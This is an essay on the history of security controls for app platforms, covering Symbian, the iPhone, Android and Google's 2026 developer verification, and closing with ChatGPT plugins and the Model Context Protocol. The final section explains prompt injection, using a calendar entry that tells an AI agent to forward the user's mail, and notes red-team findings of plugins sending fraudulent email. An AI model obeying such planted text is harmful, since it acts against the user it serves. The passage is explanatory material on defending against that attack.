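A phone app may be able to read the owner's messages, track their movements and run up their phone bill. Apple kept outside apps off the iPhone for its first year and had most of its controls ready when it let them in, so the iPhone is a strong example of a major platform putting controls first. Even so, until 2012 any iPhone app could copy the owner's address book without asking. Android also had permissions from the start, but Google didn't check the identity of most Android developers until the 2020s.

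### Symbian: worms first, then signatures

Symbian was the operating system on most smartphones of the early 2000s, including Nokia's. It accepted outside programs from 2001 and gave them access to almost everything on the phone.

Cabir, the first worm to spread from phone to phone, appeared in June 2004. It tried to send itself to nearby phones over Bluetooth, and their owners had to accept the file and agree to install it. But anyone who refused kept getting the request while the infected phone was in range, and some people accepted to make the requests stop. Commwarrior, which followed in 2005, also sent itself in picture messages, which the owners of infected phones had to pay for.

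Symbian announced version 9 of its system in February 2005, and phones with it went on sale in 2006. Every program now had to carry a signature and declare the permissions it needed. The kind of signature determined what the program could do:

| Signature | What the program could do |
|---|---|
| The developer's own, with no identity check | Ordinary functions, such as going online or reading contacts, if the user agreed at installation |
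| One from Symbian's programme, Symbian Signed | Riskier functions, such as simulating key presses |
| One with the phone maker's approval as well | The most sensitive functions, such as reading every file on the phone |

Honest developers bore much of the burden. For Symbian Signed they normally needed a certificate that cost a few hundred dollars a year, and had to pay for testing. A software company could afford this more easily than somebody who gave a program away. Hobbyists could get a signature that worked on one phone, which let them experiment but not distribute anything. Developers also had to rebuild their old programs, because version 9 could not run them.

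In 2009 two worms, Sexy View and Sexy Space, spread by text message with valid signatures from Symbian's own programme. Symbian revoked the signatures, but many phones came with revocation checking turned off, so this did not protect their owners until they turned it on. Microsoft had a similar problem with VeriSign's false certificates in 2001.

### Steve Jobs's letter

When Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007, it had no native apps from outside developers. Native apps run directly on the phone rather than in its web browser. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, told developers to write web apps instead. Some programmers got around the phone's restrictions and wrote native apps anyway, but an Apple update in September removed them.

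On 17 October Jobs changed course in an open letter, preserved in TidBITS's *Steve Jobs’s iPhone SDK Letter* (2007). He promised a software development kit (SDK), the tools for writing native apps, by February 2008. He wrote that it would take that long because Apple was trying to do "two diametrically opposed things at once": give developers an open platform and protect users from viruses and attacks on their privacy. He noted that worms had spread from phone to phone, and expected the iPhone to attract more attackers because it was so advanced.

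Jobs also praised Nokia for refusing to load any application onto some of its newest phones without a signature traceable to a known developer. He admitted that this made a phone less than "totally open", but called it a step in the right direction. Nokia's rule was less strict than he made it sound, because Symbian developers could sign a program themselves without proving their identity if it needed only ordinary permissions. Apple's system did not have that exception.

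The "few months of patience" that Jobs asked for became almost nine. Apple released a test version of the SDK in March 2008 and opened the App Store on 10 July, with about 500 apps and these controls:

- **Identity.** Developers paid $99 a year, and Apple checked who they were before it gave them a certificate.
- **Signing.** The phone refused to run an app without a valid signature that led back to Apple.
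- **Sandbox.** An app could not read other apps' files or change the operating system.
- **Review.** Apple's staff examined each app and each update before it appeared in the store.
- **Remote removal.** Jobs confirmed in August 2008 that Apple could disable an app on phones that already had it. He hoped Apple would never need to, but thought it would be irresponsible not to have the option.

Each of these controls could fail. In 2011 the security researcher Charlie Miller got a stock-price app through Apple's review, then used a flaw in how the phone checked signatures to make the app download and run code Apple had never seen. The other controls still let Apple respond, because it knew who Miller was and could withdraw his app. It did so and expelled him from its developer programme, whereas Microsoft had been able to do much less about Exploder in 1996.

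### Was safety the real reason?

Reporters at the time treated the letter mainly as a reversal. RCR Wireless' *Jobs' about-face* opened with "Steve Jobs has given in." In *Steve Jobs*, published in Fortune, Elmer-DeWitt (2007) read the letter as a tacit admission that Apple's own programmers could not do everything. If Apple had never intended to allow native apps, it can hardly have spent the summer of 2007 holding them back until they were safe.

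Apple also had commercial reasons to control what people installed. It took 30% of the price of every app, and ordinary iPhone owners could get apps only from its store. In September 2008 it rejected an app called Podcaster for duplicating a function of iTunes, Apple's own media software. The rejection protected Apple from competition but had no security benefit.

The state of the first iPhone is better evidence for Jobs's explanation. Security researchers showed in July 2007 that the phone's own programs, including its web browser, ran with full control over the device, so a hostile web page that exploited one flaw could take over the whole phone. Native apps would have had the same power, so Apple had real work to do before it could safely open the phone to outside developers. An internal email disclosed in a later lawsuit between Apple and the games company Epic also supports his explanation.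 On 2 October 2007, the software chief Bertrand Serlet urged Jobs to do outside apps properly and not rush out something half-finished. Jobs agreed, provided Apple could present the result in mid-January.

So safety probably explains the months between the letter and the store, but not the earlier ban or the store's monopoly. Apple could have signed and sandboxed apps without running the only store, and on the Mac it has let people install signed apps from outside its store since 2012. The commercial motive may even have helped security, because a company that plans to take a share of every sale needs to know who is selling and has to control installation anyway. Apple also owned the phone, the operating system and the store, so it did not need anyone else's agreement.

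### The address books

From the first day, iPhone apps needed permission to use the owner's location, but they could read the owner's contacts without it. The sandbox separated apps from one another, but Apple left the address book open to all of them.

Apps took advantage of this almost immediately. In July 2008, the App Store's first month, Apple temporarily removed Aurora Feint, a game that sent players' contact lists to its own server to find their friends. In late 2009 the Swiss programmer Nicolas Seriot wrote SpyPhone, which showed how much personal data, including the address book, an app could read without breaking out of the sandbox.

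Apple still didn't add a prompt for access to contacts until after a scandal. In February 2012 Arun Thampi, a developer in Singapore, was studying the traffic between his iPhone and Path, a social network for close friends. He noticed that the app had uploaded his entire address book, including names, email addresses and phone numbers, without asking. Path used the contacts to suggest friends. Its chief executive, Dave Morin, apologized and said Path had deleted the contacts it had collected. The company released a version that asked first.

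Two members of the US Congress wrote to Apple within a week. Apple replied that apps that collected contacts without permission were breaking its rules, and that a future version of its software would require the user's explicit approval. That version, iOS 6, came out in September 2012 and added prompts for contacts, calendars, reminders and photos. Apps had been able to read contacts for four years and two months by then.

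Path had broken a rule that Apple's software did not enforce. Apple's reviewers might have caught the violation, but an app that uploads contacts can look the same on the screen as one that doesn't, and Thampi found the upload only because he was examining the network traffic. A permission prompt works even if a reviewer misses something, but Apple's came too late for the people whose contacts Path had already collected.

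### Android's lists of permissions

The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Google opened its store, then called Android Market, with much lighter checks than Apple's. Developers paid a one-time $25 fee and could publish without waiting for a review. Google could remotely remove apps from people's phones, and Android ran each app in its own sandbox.

Android was ahead of Apple in one respect, because it required every app to declare its permissions, including access to contacts. The user saw the list just before installation and could accept all of it or cancel. Someone who wanted a flashlight app but did not want to share their location had to find one that didn't request it.

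In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people read the lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online, recruited through advertisements in apps, and in a laboratory they interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that the permissions existed.

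The survey also included three questions about what particular permissions would let an app do, and only 3% of respondents answered all three correctly. The respondents came through an advertisement, so they were not a random sample, and people have trouble remembering what they looked at. But the laboratory study, which did not rely on memory alone, had the same result for attention.

The lists were still useful to some people. One in five laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when a permission had stopped them from installing an app. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect others by writing critical reviews. This works only if enough of them use the app and understand its permissions, so it is less likely to help with obscure apps than popular ones.

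Android had also made the permission lists easy to ignore. They appeared after the person had already chosen an app, and they didn't help people choose because almost every app had one. *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011) examined 856 free Android apps and found that 93% asked for at least one permission that Android classed as dangerous.

### Prompts during use

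A version of Android released in July 2013 contained a hidden settings page, App Ops, where owners could switch off an app's individual permissions. Google removed the page in an update that December. Google told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wanted to keep the page, that it had released App Ops by accident and that using it could break some apps. For example, an app that expects to read the contacts list may crash when Android blocks access.

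With Android 6, in October 2015, Google officially began requiring apps to ask for a sensitive permission when they first needed it. The user could refuse and still keep the app. A request for the camera makes more sense to someone who has just pressed the button to take a photo than to someone reading a list of permissions before installation.

To avoid breaking older apps, Google applied the new rules only to apps whose developers had updated them for Android 6. Other apps could still request every permission at installation, although users could later switch permissions off in the settings. This gave developers who wanted a lot of data a reason not to update. Google closed this loophole in 2018 by rejecting first new apps, and then updates, that did not follow the newer rules.

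Prompts during use are also weak, because most appear only once. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded how apps used their permissions. Afterwards, 80% said they would have liked to block at least one use, and overall they wanted to block about a third of all uses. Many of the unwelcome uses happened when the person was not looking at the app. Asking every time would have been impractical, because apps used these permissions constantly and people would soon have approved everything out of habit, as many now do with AI agents.

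### Who wrote the app?

Android always required apps to be signed, but developers could create their own certificates without proving who they were. The signature showed that an update came from the same developer as the original app, but not who that developer was. The weakness became obvious in 2011, when Google found a family of malicious apps called DroidDream in its store. Google removed them remotely from about 260,000 phones, but the developers of such apps could open new accounts under other names.

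In 2023, Google began verifying developers on its app store, now called Google Play. Companies had to supply a number from Dun & Bradstreet, whose business register VeriSign had used to check ActiveX publishers in 1996. The checks did not cover apps that people *sideload*, or install from outside an app store, for example from a website.

On 25 August 2025 Google announced that it would extend the requirement to almost all of Android. Every app on a certified device, meaning one that comes with Google's own services, would have to come from a verified developer, according to *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025). F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, estimated that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, 2026).

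Frey compared the check to showing identification at an airport, which is separate from the bag search. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app. The aim was to stop people from returning with new malicious apps after Google had removed their earlier ones. Google's plan is close to the rule Jobs attributed to Nokia eighteen years earlier.

To register, a developer supplies a legal name, address and contact details, usually pays $25, and may have to upload a government ID. The developer also proves ownership of each app by submitting a copy signed with the app's secret key. Before installation, a new service on the phone checks whether the app belongs to a verified developer.

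### What changed on 30 September 2026

Google planned to apply the rule in September 2026 to any app installed in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where app scams were common. The rule took effect on 30 September, but it covers only apps from seven participating stores: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion.

Google's *Frequently asked questions* stated in July that the deadline did not yet apply to sideloaded apps in those countries or to other stores, although some reports suggested that sideloaded apps would stop installing normally on the same day. So the first stage left out the sideloaded apps that Google had used to justify the plan. Frey had reported more than 50 times as much malware from sideloaded sources as from Google Play, and Android Authority later quoted a Google figure of more than 90 times.

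In November Google announced that the rule will spread worldwide from January 2027, again starting with the seven stores and extending to every source of apps over several months. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reported that developers had registered millions of apps, which account for more than 99% of Android installations. That suggests most people will notice little, but it is weaker evidence about security, because a malicious app may do great harm with very few installations.

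Google has also added exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share apps on up to 50 devices, raised from an initial 20, without paying a fee or providing a government ID. Developers can install any app from a computer over a cable. Other people who want an unregistered app can use an "advanced flow", which became available in August. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes the steps. The owner turns on a setting in the phone's developer options, unlocks the phone again and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. They then restart the phone and wait 24 hours before they can allow unregistered apps, either for seven days or indefinitely.

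The one-day wait is a response to scammers who call people and talk them through installing a fake banking app. The caller can explain away an ordinary warning, but the wait gives the victim time to think or ask a relative. But *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports an Android Authority poll in which 82% said that the process was overkill or made Android less open. Readers of a website for Android enthusiasts are probably more likely than most people to sideload apps, and less likely to fall for such a call.

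The controls on all three systems now have these dates:

| Control | Platform | When it existed | Lag from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and declared permissions, mandatory on new phones | Symbian | 2006 | About 5 years |
| Identity, signing, sandbox and review | iPhone | July 2008 | None |
| Prompt before an app reads contacts | iPhone | September 2012 | 4 years and 2 months |
| Declared permissions and remote removal | Android | October 2008 | None |
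| Prompts during use, for updated apps | Android | October 2015 | 7 years |
| Verified developers on Google Play | Android | From 2023 | About 15 years |
| Verified developers in seven stores, four countries | Android | September 2026 | Nearly 18 years |
| Verified developers for all sources | Android | Not by December 2026 | More than 18 years |

### The objections of open-source developers

Google's developer registration requirement threatens F-Droid most. F-Droid builds apps from published source code and signs many of them itself, and many of its contributors use pseudonyms and don't want to give Google their legal names. In September 2025 it warned that the requirement could end the project. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Free Software Foundation and the Tor Project among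 the other groups that signed an open letter against the requirement. By June 2026 more than 70 organizations in 23 countries supported the Keep Android Open campaign against it.

The campaign argues that Google already scans apps for malware and that an ID check does not make code safer. It says malware authors can register too, while a dissident who writes a privacy tool may not dare to. Exploder's valid signature showed that an identity check doesn't make code safe, but this doesn't rebut Google's point about repeat offenders. A scammer who needs a new identity for every account will find it harder to return, even if some manage it with stolen or borrowed papers. Google has not published evidence of how many scammers the check would stop.

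Keep Android Open also exaggerates when it says that Google will block every unregistered app with "no opt-out", since the same page describes the advanced flow at length. But it is right that the flow depends on Google Play Services. Google can change Play Services without updating the operating system, so people who rely on the flow have to trust Google to keep it.

The dispute is also about who should have this power. A company that can stop a scammer's app everywhere can also stop an app that a government dislikes. In October 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, which protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. On Android, people could have installed such an app from a website without Google's involvement. From 2027 the developer of such an app will have to register with Google, limit it to 50 devices, or persuade users to go through the advanced flow.

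In June, The Hacker News reported that Google still had not explained, ahead of the rule's worldwide start, how developers could appeal if it flagged them by mistake or how long it would keep their personal data. Google also had no route for a store like F-Droid that could not prove ownership of each app without changing how it worked. Google has since published a guide to registering apps on open-source stores. F-Droid still objects to the rule but is also preparing its largest update in ten years (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*).

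## What the cases have in common and what explains the order

Of the platforms above, only the iPhone opened with identity, permissioning and revocation all in place. The others had none, one or two of these, and some still lack one. The table shows how long after release each control arrived. A zero means the control was ready when outsiders arrived, and a dash means the date is unclear from the records.

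| Platform and release | Identity | Permissioning | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java applets, 1995 | About 2 years (available) | 0 (mandatory) | – |
| ActiveX, August 1996 | 0 (default) | Missing after 8 years | At most 3 years (available) |
| Symbian, 2001 | About 5 years (mandatory for riskier functions) | About 5 years (mandatory) | At most 8 years (available) |
| PyPI, 2003 | 16 years (available), about 20 (mandatory) | Missing after 23 years | – |
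| Firefox extensions, November 2004 | 11 years (default), nearly 12 (mandatory) | At most 8 years (available), 13 (mandatory) | At most 10 years (available) |
| AWS, March 2006 | 4½ years (available) | At most 11 months between accounts, 4½ years within one (available) | 4½ years for a single user (available) |
| Twitter, September 2006 | 2½ years (available), nearly 4 (mandatory) | – | At most 4 years (available) |
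| Facebook apps, May 2007 | – | About 3 years for a list of data, nearly 8 for friends' consent (mandatory for most apps) | – |
| iPhone apps, July 2008 | 0 (mandatory) | 0 (mandatory), but 4 years for contacts | 0 (available) |
| Android apps, October 2008 | About 15 years (mandatory on Google Play) | 0 (mandatory), but 7 years for prompts during use | 0 (available) |
| Google accounts, by October 2008 | At least 8½ years (mandatory for risky apps) | – | – |
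| Chrome extensions, December 2009 | 9 to 10 years (mandatory) | 0 (mandatory), but nearly 9 years for a choice of sites | 0 (available) |
| Azure, February 2010 | – | 5 years and 8 months (available) | – |
| npm, 2010 | 7 years (available), 12 (mandatory for the most-used packages) | Missing after 16 years | – |

Identity means different things across the cases. On Chrome, PyPI and npm it is a second login factor for people who publish updates, in AWS it is a way to tell the users of one account apart, and on Twitter it is the key that identifies an app. Mozilla's signature only loosely counts as identity, because it showed that a file had passed a check, not who wrote it.

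Java, the iPhone, Android and Chrome had permissioning at release. Every other platform with a known date took about three years or more, except for AWS's permissions between whole accounts, which came sooner. Three of the four early platforms were then slow to establish who their developers were. A company that already confines programs may see less reason to check their authors, though Microsoft made the opposite choice with ActiveX, which identified authors but did not confine programs.

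The zeros make the first controls look better than they were. The longer lags beside them show that making a control compulsory often took years more: about a year and a half for Twitter's tokens, five years for npm's second factor, and at least thirteen years for the second factor on AWS's root user.

Newer platforms did not consistently do better. Azure and npm both opened after the four early platforms but still added their controls late, while Java, the oldest in the table, had its sandbox on the first day. The spread of security knowledge over time therefore cannot fully explain the lags. Four other explanations each account for some of them, but each fits at least one platform poorly.

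### Market pressure to ship first

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure software at least as much on incentives as on technical failings. A network becomes more valuable as more people use it. The first copy of a program may cost millions and the next almost nothing, and switching to a rival is expensive for users. These conditions favour a single winner, so companies gain much by arriving early. He considered it perfectly rational in such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

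A platform's owner also has to attract developers, whose programs bring in users, and compulsory security makes developers' work harder. Anderson's example was Windows NT, whose access controls often made no difference because most applications ran with an administrator's powers or needed dangerous services switched on. Owners also courted developers by leaving users to bear most of the support costs.

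If Anderson is right, controls that burden developers should come late, and owners should tighten them once developers can't easily leave. Android fits this pattern well. It opened its store three months after Apple's and put off verifying developers for about fifteen years. It did require developers to declare permissions from the start, but this was a small burden.

Chrome is harder to explain. It opened to extensions five years after Firefox and needed developers badly, but it still made them declare permissions and work within limits. PyPI is hard to explain for the opposite reason. It was the main registry for Python and faced no obvious competition, yet it has some of the longest lags in the table.

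A race also doesn't explain why established companies stayed slow. Amazon was long past its version 3 when it began to require a second factor for root users. Anderson's point about switching costs could explain this, since customers who cannot easily leave put little pressure on a company to improve. But then the theory can explain both why companies tighten controls after the race is over and why they neglect them, which makes it hard to test on these cases.

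### Ignorance of what needs controlling

An argument made in 1980 by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, suggests a more innocent explanation. He argued that while a technology is young, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

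Late controls in these cases mostly addressed problems that someone had pointed out years earlier, whereas the first half of the dilemma, applied to platforms, predicts that they will mostly address harms nobody had foreseen. Garfinkel criticized Amazon's handling of keys three years before the company previewed separate users. A developer described the trick behind the Google Docs worm more than five years before it spread, and Seriot demonstrated the theft of iPhone contacts in 2009, almost three years before Apple added a prompt.

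In hindsight, the warnings that came true stand out. A manager at Google in 2011 had no easy way to tell that this message to a mailing list mattered more than all the others. Not knowing which danger to take seriously probably explains part of the delay. It is a weak excuse for Azure, whose customers were asking for finer permissions.

The second half of the dilemma fits much better. Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its *control cost*, and he used *entrenchment* to describe how a technology becomes harder to change as other things come to depend on it. Firefox's old extensions show both. Mozilla could have required permissions in 2004 by publishing some rules and a narrower set of commands, but by 2017 requiring them meant disabling programs that people used every day.

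According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge believed that experience with similar decisions could prevent big mistakes even when nobody yet knew how a new technology would work in practice. Apple could learn from Symbian's worms, for example, and Google from the faults of Firefox's extensions. He also recommended keeping several options open and preferring choices whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he criticized the dilemma himself and developed ideas for keeping technologies controllable, work that people leave out when they cite the dilemma as proof that early control is impossible.

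### Harm that falls on others

Anderson's paper contains another explanation, which does not depend on a race. He compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

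Anderson concluded that trouble is likely when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer if it fails. The comparison makes it harder to blame low spending, though it was not an experiment and the countries differed in other ways. In the TechRadar interview *Security and your mother's Linux box*, he applied the same reasoning to software companies, saying they lack a proper incentive to ship good products because their users are the ones who suffer when the products fail. He added that the car industry had needed two generations to fix this problem.

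On this view, a platform's owner will act quickly when the harm falls on the owner and slowly when it falls on others. Facebook is the clearest example. Its early rules hurt users' friends most, and those friends waited nearly eight years for a say. Amazon's early customers likewise faced the bill if a thief used their keys to start servers.

Apple added its address book prompt after the lack of one hurt Apple itself. It had left its software unchanged after the Aurora Feint case in 2008, but the Path scandal damaged its reputation, and the prompt arrived seven months later.

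The explanation fits controls that came before any scandal less well. Malicious apps would have harmed iPhone owners far more directly than Apple, but Apple built its sandbox before it opened the iPhone to outside developers. It may have expected to take the blame, though almost any early control could be explained that way afterwards. Capital One also fits poorly. The bank stood to suffer from a breach but still gave its firewall more access than it needed, which suggests that liability doesn't help much when the liable company doesn't notice the risk.

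### Central ownership of distribution

*Platform Rules*, by Boudreau and Hagiu, treats platform owners as private regulators. A *multi-sided platform* brings together groups that need each other, such as developers and users, and its owner decides who may join and how they may deal with one another. Boudreau and Hagiu studied Facebook, the programming contest site TopCoder, the Roppongi Hills property development in Tokyo, and Harvard Business School, and found that the owners combined prices with legal, technical and other rules.

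This suggests that controls should come early where one company owns the route by which programs reach users, because that company can impose rules without negotiating and can profit from them. For example, it can use the techniques that keep out impostors to keep out competitors too. Anderson described printer makers that used cryptography to check whether a toner cartridge was genuine. If it was a competitor's, the printer quietly dropped from 1,200 dots per inch to 300.

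More specifically, the theory predicts that an owner will build controls that serve its business before those that only protect users. The iPhone fits this closely. Identity checks, signing and the store helped Apple collect its 30%, and all were ready in July 2008. The permission prompt for contacts earned Apple nothing and came four years later. The sandbox fits less well because it protected users from the start, but it also protected the phone and Apple's reputation.

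Owning the platform wasn't enough by itself to produce early controls. Facebook could cut off any app and Amazon ran every computer in its cloud, yet both added controls years late. Sun, by contrast, had no store and no say over which web pages carried Java applets, but it could still confine every applet because the software that ran them enforced the limits. So permissions depend mostly on who writes the software that runs a program, while checking authors is much easier for a company that controls distribution.

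Entrenchment (the second half of Collingridge's dilemma) has the best support of the four explanations, because it appears in almost every late retrofit. But it explains why delays grew long, not why owners started without the controls. The incentives Anderson described seem to explain that better than ignorance does. Ownership mainly determined which controls an owner could impose when it wanted to.

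### Ambitious designs that few people adopted

So far it may seem that owners should simply have built everything first. Two large identity projects are a warning against this.

X.500 was a plan from the 1980s for a worldwide online directory of people, computers and printers. Each organization would maintain its own part, and every entry would have a globally unique name. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) argues that the directory was unlikely ever to be built, because organizations regard their lists of staff and customers as valuable or secret. It gives the example of the CIA adding its list of agents. The plan also required everyone to use a single naming system, when too many organizations already had their own. Haidar contrasts X.500, which failed because it was too complex, with LDAP, a simpler directory standard that was good enough to ship.

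The plan also held back secure email. Privacy Enhanced Mail, or PEM, adopted the certificates designed for X.500 and required them all to trace back to a single global authority. According to Ellison and colleagues, PEM missed its chance while waiting for that authority. Phil Zimmermann's rival program PGP, introduced in 1991, let users vouch for one another's keys, so people could start using it at once.

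Removing PEM's identity requirement was evidently not enough to make people want encrypted email. One version dropped certificates altogether and, after some use in a small community, died out like the original. Another made certificates optional and attracted little interest.

Microsoft launched Passport in 1999 to give the existing web a common login. A participating shop sent its visitors to Microsoft's server, which checked their identity and sent them back. By Anderson's account, Passport had 40 million users by 2001 and handled an average of 400 logins a second. But it kept every user's credit card details in one place, which made it a huge target for thieves, and anyone who stole a person's cookie file could impersonate them. Anderson saw it less as a security product than as an attempt to control the markets for web servers and shopping data.

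"Failure" is a slightly misleading word, given those 40 million users. Passport came with Microsoft's own services, such as Hotmail, and people used it there, but it failed elsewhere. Microsoft later acknowledged that few outside sites had adopted it, and that few people used it even on those, because they felt Microsoft had no place in the transaction. Cameron, then Microsoft's identity architect, turned this into a general rule in *The Laws of Identity* (2005). The rule, as summarized in Equals Drummond's *The Third Corollary of Identifiers* (2005), is that a system should disclose identifying information only to parties with a necessary and justifiable place in the relationship. Cameron also observed that businesses preferred their own makeshift logins to a better system they didn't control.

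Haidar's explanation is that nobody would give one company control over everyone's identity. Haidar also reports that three or four companies now verify users' identities for most of the consumer web through their login buttons. People did come to accept powerful intermediaries, but this happened after 2001 and with several companies rather than one.

Neither project is a clean test of building controls first. Both needed thousands of independent organizations to agree, whereas Apple could decide alone. Passport also arrived years after the web had opened, so it was a retrofit. Still, both projects show that an identity system can fail because it requires too much of too many people.

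### Zittrain's argument for unvetted programs

In *The Generative Internet* (2006), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain made a broader case for openness. He called a technology *generative* if it can produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". Personal computers and the internet were generative because anyone could write a program and anyone else could run it without permission from the manufacturer or network operator.

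His comparison was with CompuServe, an online service that had almost two million subscribers by 1994. Subscribers could read news, send email and play simple games, but CompuServe or its partners had to write every feature, and the service's main functions hardly changed as it grew. Meanwhile, no big software company moved quickly to connect ordinary Windows computers to the internet. Peter Tattam, who worked in the psychology department at the University of Tasmania, wrote a program called Trumpet Winsock that connected them, and Microsoft later built the same function into Windows 95.

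Zittrain also pointed out that the drawbacks of closing a platform are hard to see. Buyers can compare a safe device with a risky one, but they can't consider programs that nobody has written yet. The lags in the table have the same bias, because they measure how long a control was missing but leave out any useful programs that a control prevented.

*Number crunch* (2011), a post on Zittrain's Future of the Internet site, describes a related idea called the procrastination principle. If something can work well, its designers need not anticipate every problem, because somebody can fix the flaws later. The early internet had no fixed limit on simultaneous users, so when it became crowded, it slowed down for everybody instead of turning people away.

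The iPhone complicates the argument, since developers rushed to write apps for it even though Apple vetted every one. Still, Apple rejected Podcaster for competing with its own software, which is the sort of loss that worried Zittrain, and nobody can count the apps that developers never started because they expected Apple to reject them.

It also matters which control a platform imposes. If the platform vets authors or their programs, someone like Tattam needs approval before he can reach users. A sandbox requires no such approval, and Java applets ran without it. But a strict sandbox would probably have stopped Trumpet Winsock too, because the program gave Windows a networking ability that it lacked. Permissions, like a reviewer, can block a use that the platform's designers did not anticipate.

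Zittrain favored openness, but he accepted that malicious programs were a real and growing threat, and thought that defenders of openness had ignored them for too long. He had little faith in warnings about unsigned software, because users could not tell which programs were safe and would often refuse good ones. He suggested, among other things, a computer with a "safe" mode and an "experimental" mode, where people could try suspect programs without endangering everything else.

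### What waiting costs

The procrastination principle works well for network capacity because no program relies on a connection being slow, so engineers can speed it up later without breaking anything. But programs do come to rely on a missing permission check. When Mozilla, Twitter and npm closed such gaps, they stopped harmless programs from working, even though the developers had followed the old rules.

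Owners usually try to limit the breakage by exempting existing users from new controls, but this leaves the old risk in place, as happened with Facebook's existing apps and Amazon's existing buckets. Even a complete retrofit can't protect data that has already left the platform.

Loosening a strict rule is much easier than tightening a loose one, as Java's later permissions showed. This favours starting with narrow permissions and widening them when developers show a need. It is not a strong argument for checking every author from the start, because that turns some people away before anyone learns what they would have made.

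### How far the cases support these conclusions

Fourteen platforms are a small sample, and they were included partly because their failures are well documented. The table may also miss the cases that best support Zittrain, because few people would have written about a strict platform that never attracted developers.

The cases are not independent either. Apple had Symbian's worms in mind when it designed the App Store, and Google based Chrome's extension system on a study of what was wrong with Firefox's. Mozilla later borrowed from Chrome. Google ran both Chrome and Android, so the four platforms with permissions at release came from only three companies and perhaps reflect even fewer separate discoveries.

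Some of the zero lags depend on judgement. The iPhone's lag, for example, is four years if the contacts prompt counts as its first proper permission. Explanations are also easy to fit to cases whose outcomes are already known. Market pressure, for instance, can readily explain both haste and delay.

Comparisons within one company are more informative, because they hold its wealth and much of its expertise constant. Microsoft's browser confined Java applets but gave ActiveX programs full access. Google launched Chrome extensions with detailed permissions in 2009, then opened its cloud servers in 2013 with three broad roles. Both companies knew how to do better, so their different choices point to incentives and technical inheritance, but two companies are too few to show how much each of these mattered.

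### When controls came early

No single condition guaranteed an early control, and Azure was late despite having Amazon's example and full command of its own system. The early ones mostly appeared where several of these conditions held together:

- No outside programs depended on the control's absence, so developers had nothing to rewrite.
- The designers had recently seen a similar platform get into trouble, as Apple had with Symbian and Google with Firefox.
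- One company ran the part of the system that had to enforce the control. For permissions this was the software that ran the programs, and for identity it was usually the store.
- The control helped the owner's business, like Apple's checks on the people selling apps, or asked little of developers, like Chrome's manifest.

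## Connecting AI agents to tools, 2023 to 2026

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces only text. It needs another program to act on what it writes. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant when their dentist appointment is, and the assistant has a connection to their calendar:

1. The calendar's server sends the assistant a list of *tools*, the actions it offers. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs.
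2. The assistant's software gives this list to the model together with the user's question.
3. The model writes a request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, such as "search events" with the word "dentist".
4. The software passes the request to the server, which searches the calendar.
5. The server returns the appointment, and the software adds it to the text the model is reading. The model then answers the user or writes another request.

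An AI agent may go through these steps hundreds of times in one task. The software can block a request or ask the user to approve it, and the server can refuse it if it lacks a valid token. If neither stops the request, it is carried out as the model wrote it.

The model also reads the tool descriptions and results, so whoever writes them can try to influence it. For example, a calendar entry might contain the sentence "forward the user's mail to this address", and the model might do so. This attack is called *prompt injection*. Access tokens don't prevent it, because the request still comes from the right assistant acting for the right user.

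### ChatGPT plugins

Developers were already experimenting with tools when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins on 23 March 2023. According to *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the first twelve plugins came from companies such as Expedia, Slack and Instacart, and other developers had to join a waitlist. Before the launch, OpenAI and outside testers attacked the system and found that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent email. This was one reason OpenAI expanded access gradually.

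Each plugin had a manifest, as Chrome extensions do, with one description for people, another for the model and an entry for the login method. That entry could specify OAuth, or it could be "none", as in OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list. OpenAI approved plugins before listing them, and users chose which ones to turn on for a conversation.

OpenAI put stricter limits on the two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox without internet access. Plugins therefore launched with a login method, a review and some permissions. OpenAI could do this because it controlled both the chatbot and the list of plugins. But it also expected open standards for these connections to emerge, and an open standard has no single owner who can check everyone who uses it.

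### A protocol without a login

On 25 November 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A developer can write one MCP server for a database, and any AI application that supports the protocol can use that server. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems.

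The first specification had no authorization framework, so servers had no standard way to check who was calling or what the user had approved. Its defenders can point out that the first servers ran on the user's own machine and that strangers on the internet could not reach them. Willison (2024), in *25th November 2024*, described how Claude's desktop app started each server as a separate process and exchanged messages with it through standard input and output. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new open protocol lets AI systems tap into any data source* also reported that only local connections worked at first, though Anthropic promised tools for remote servers "soon".

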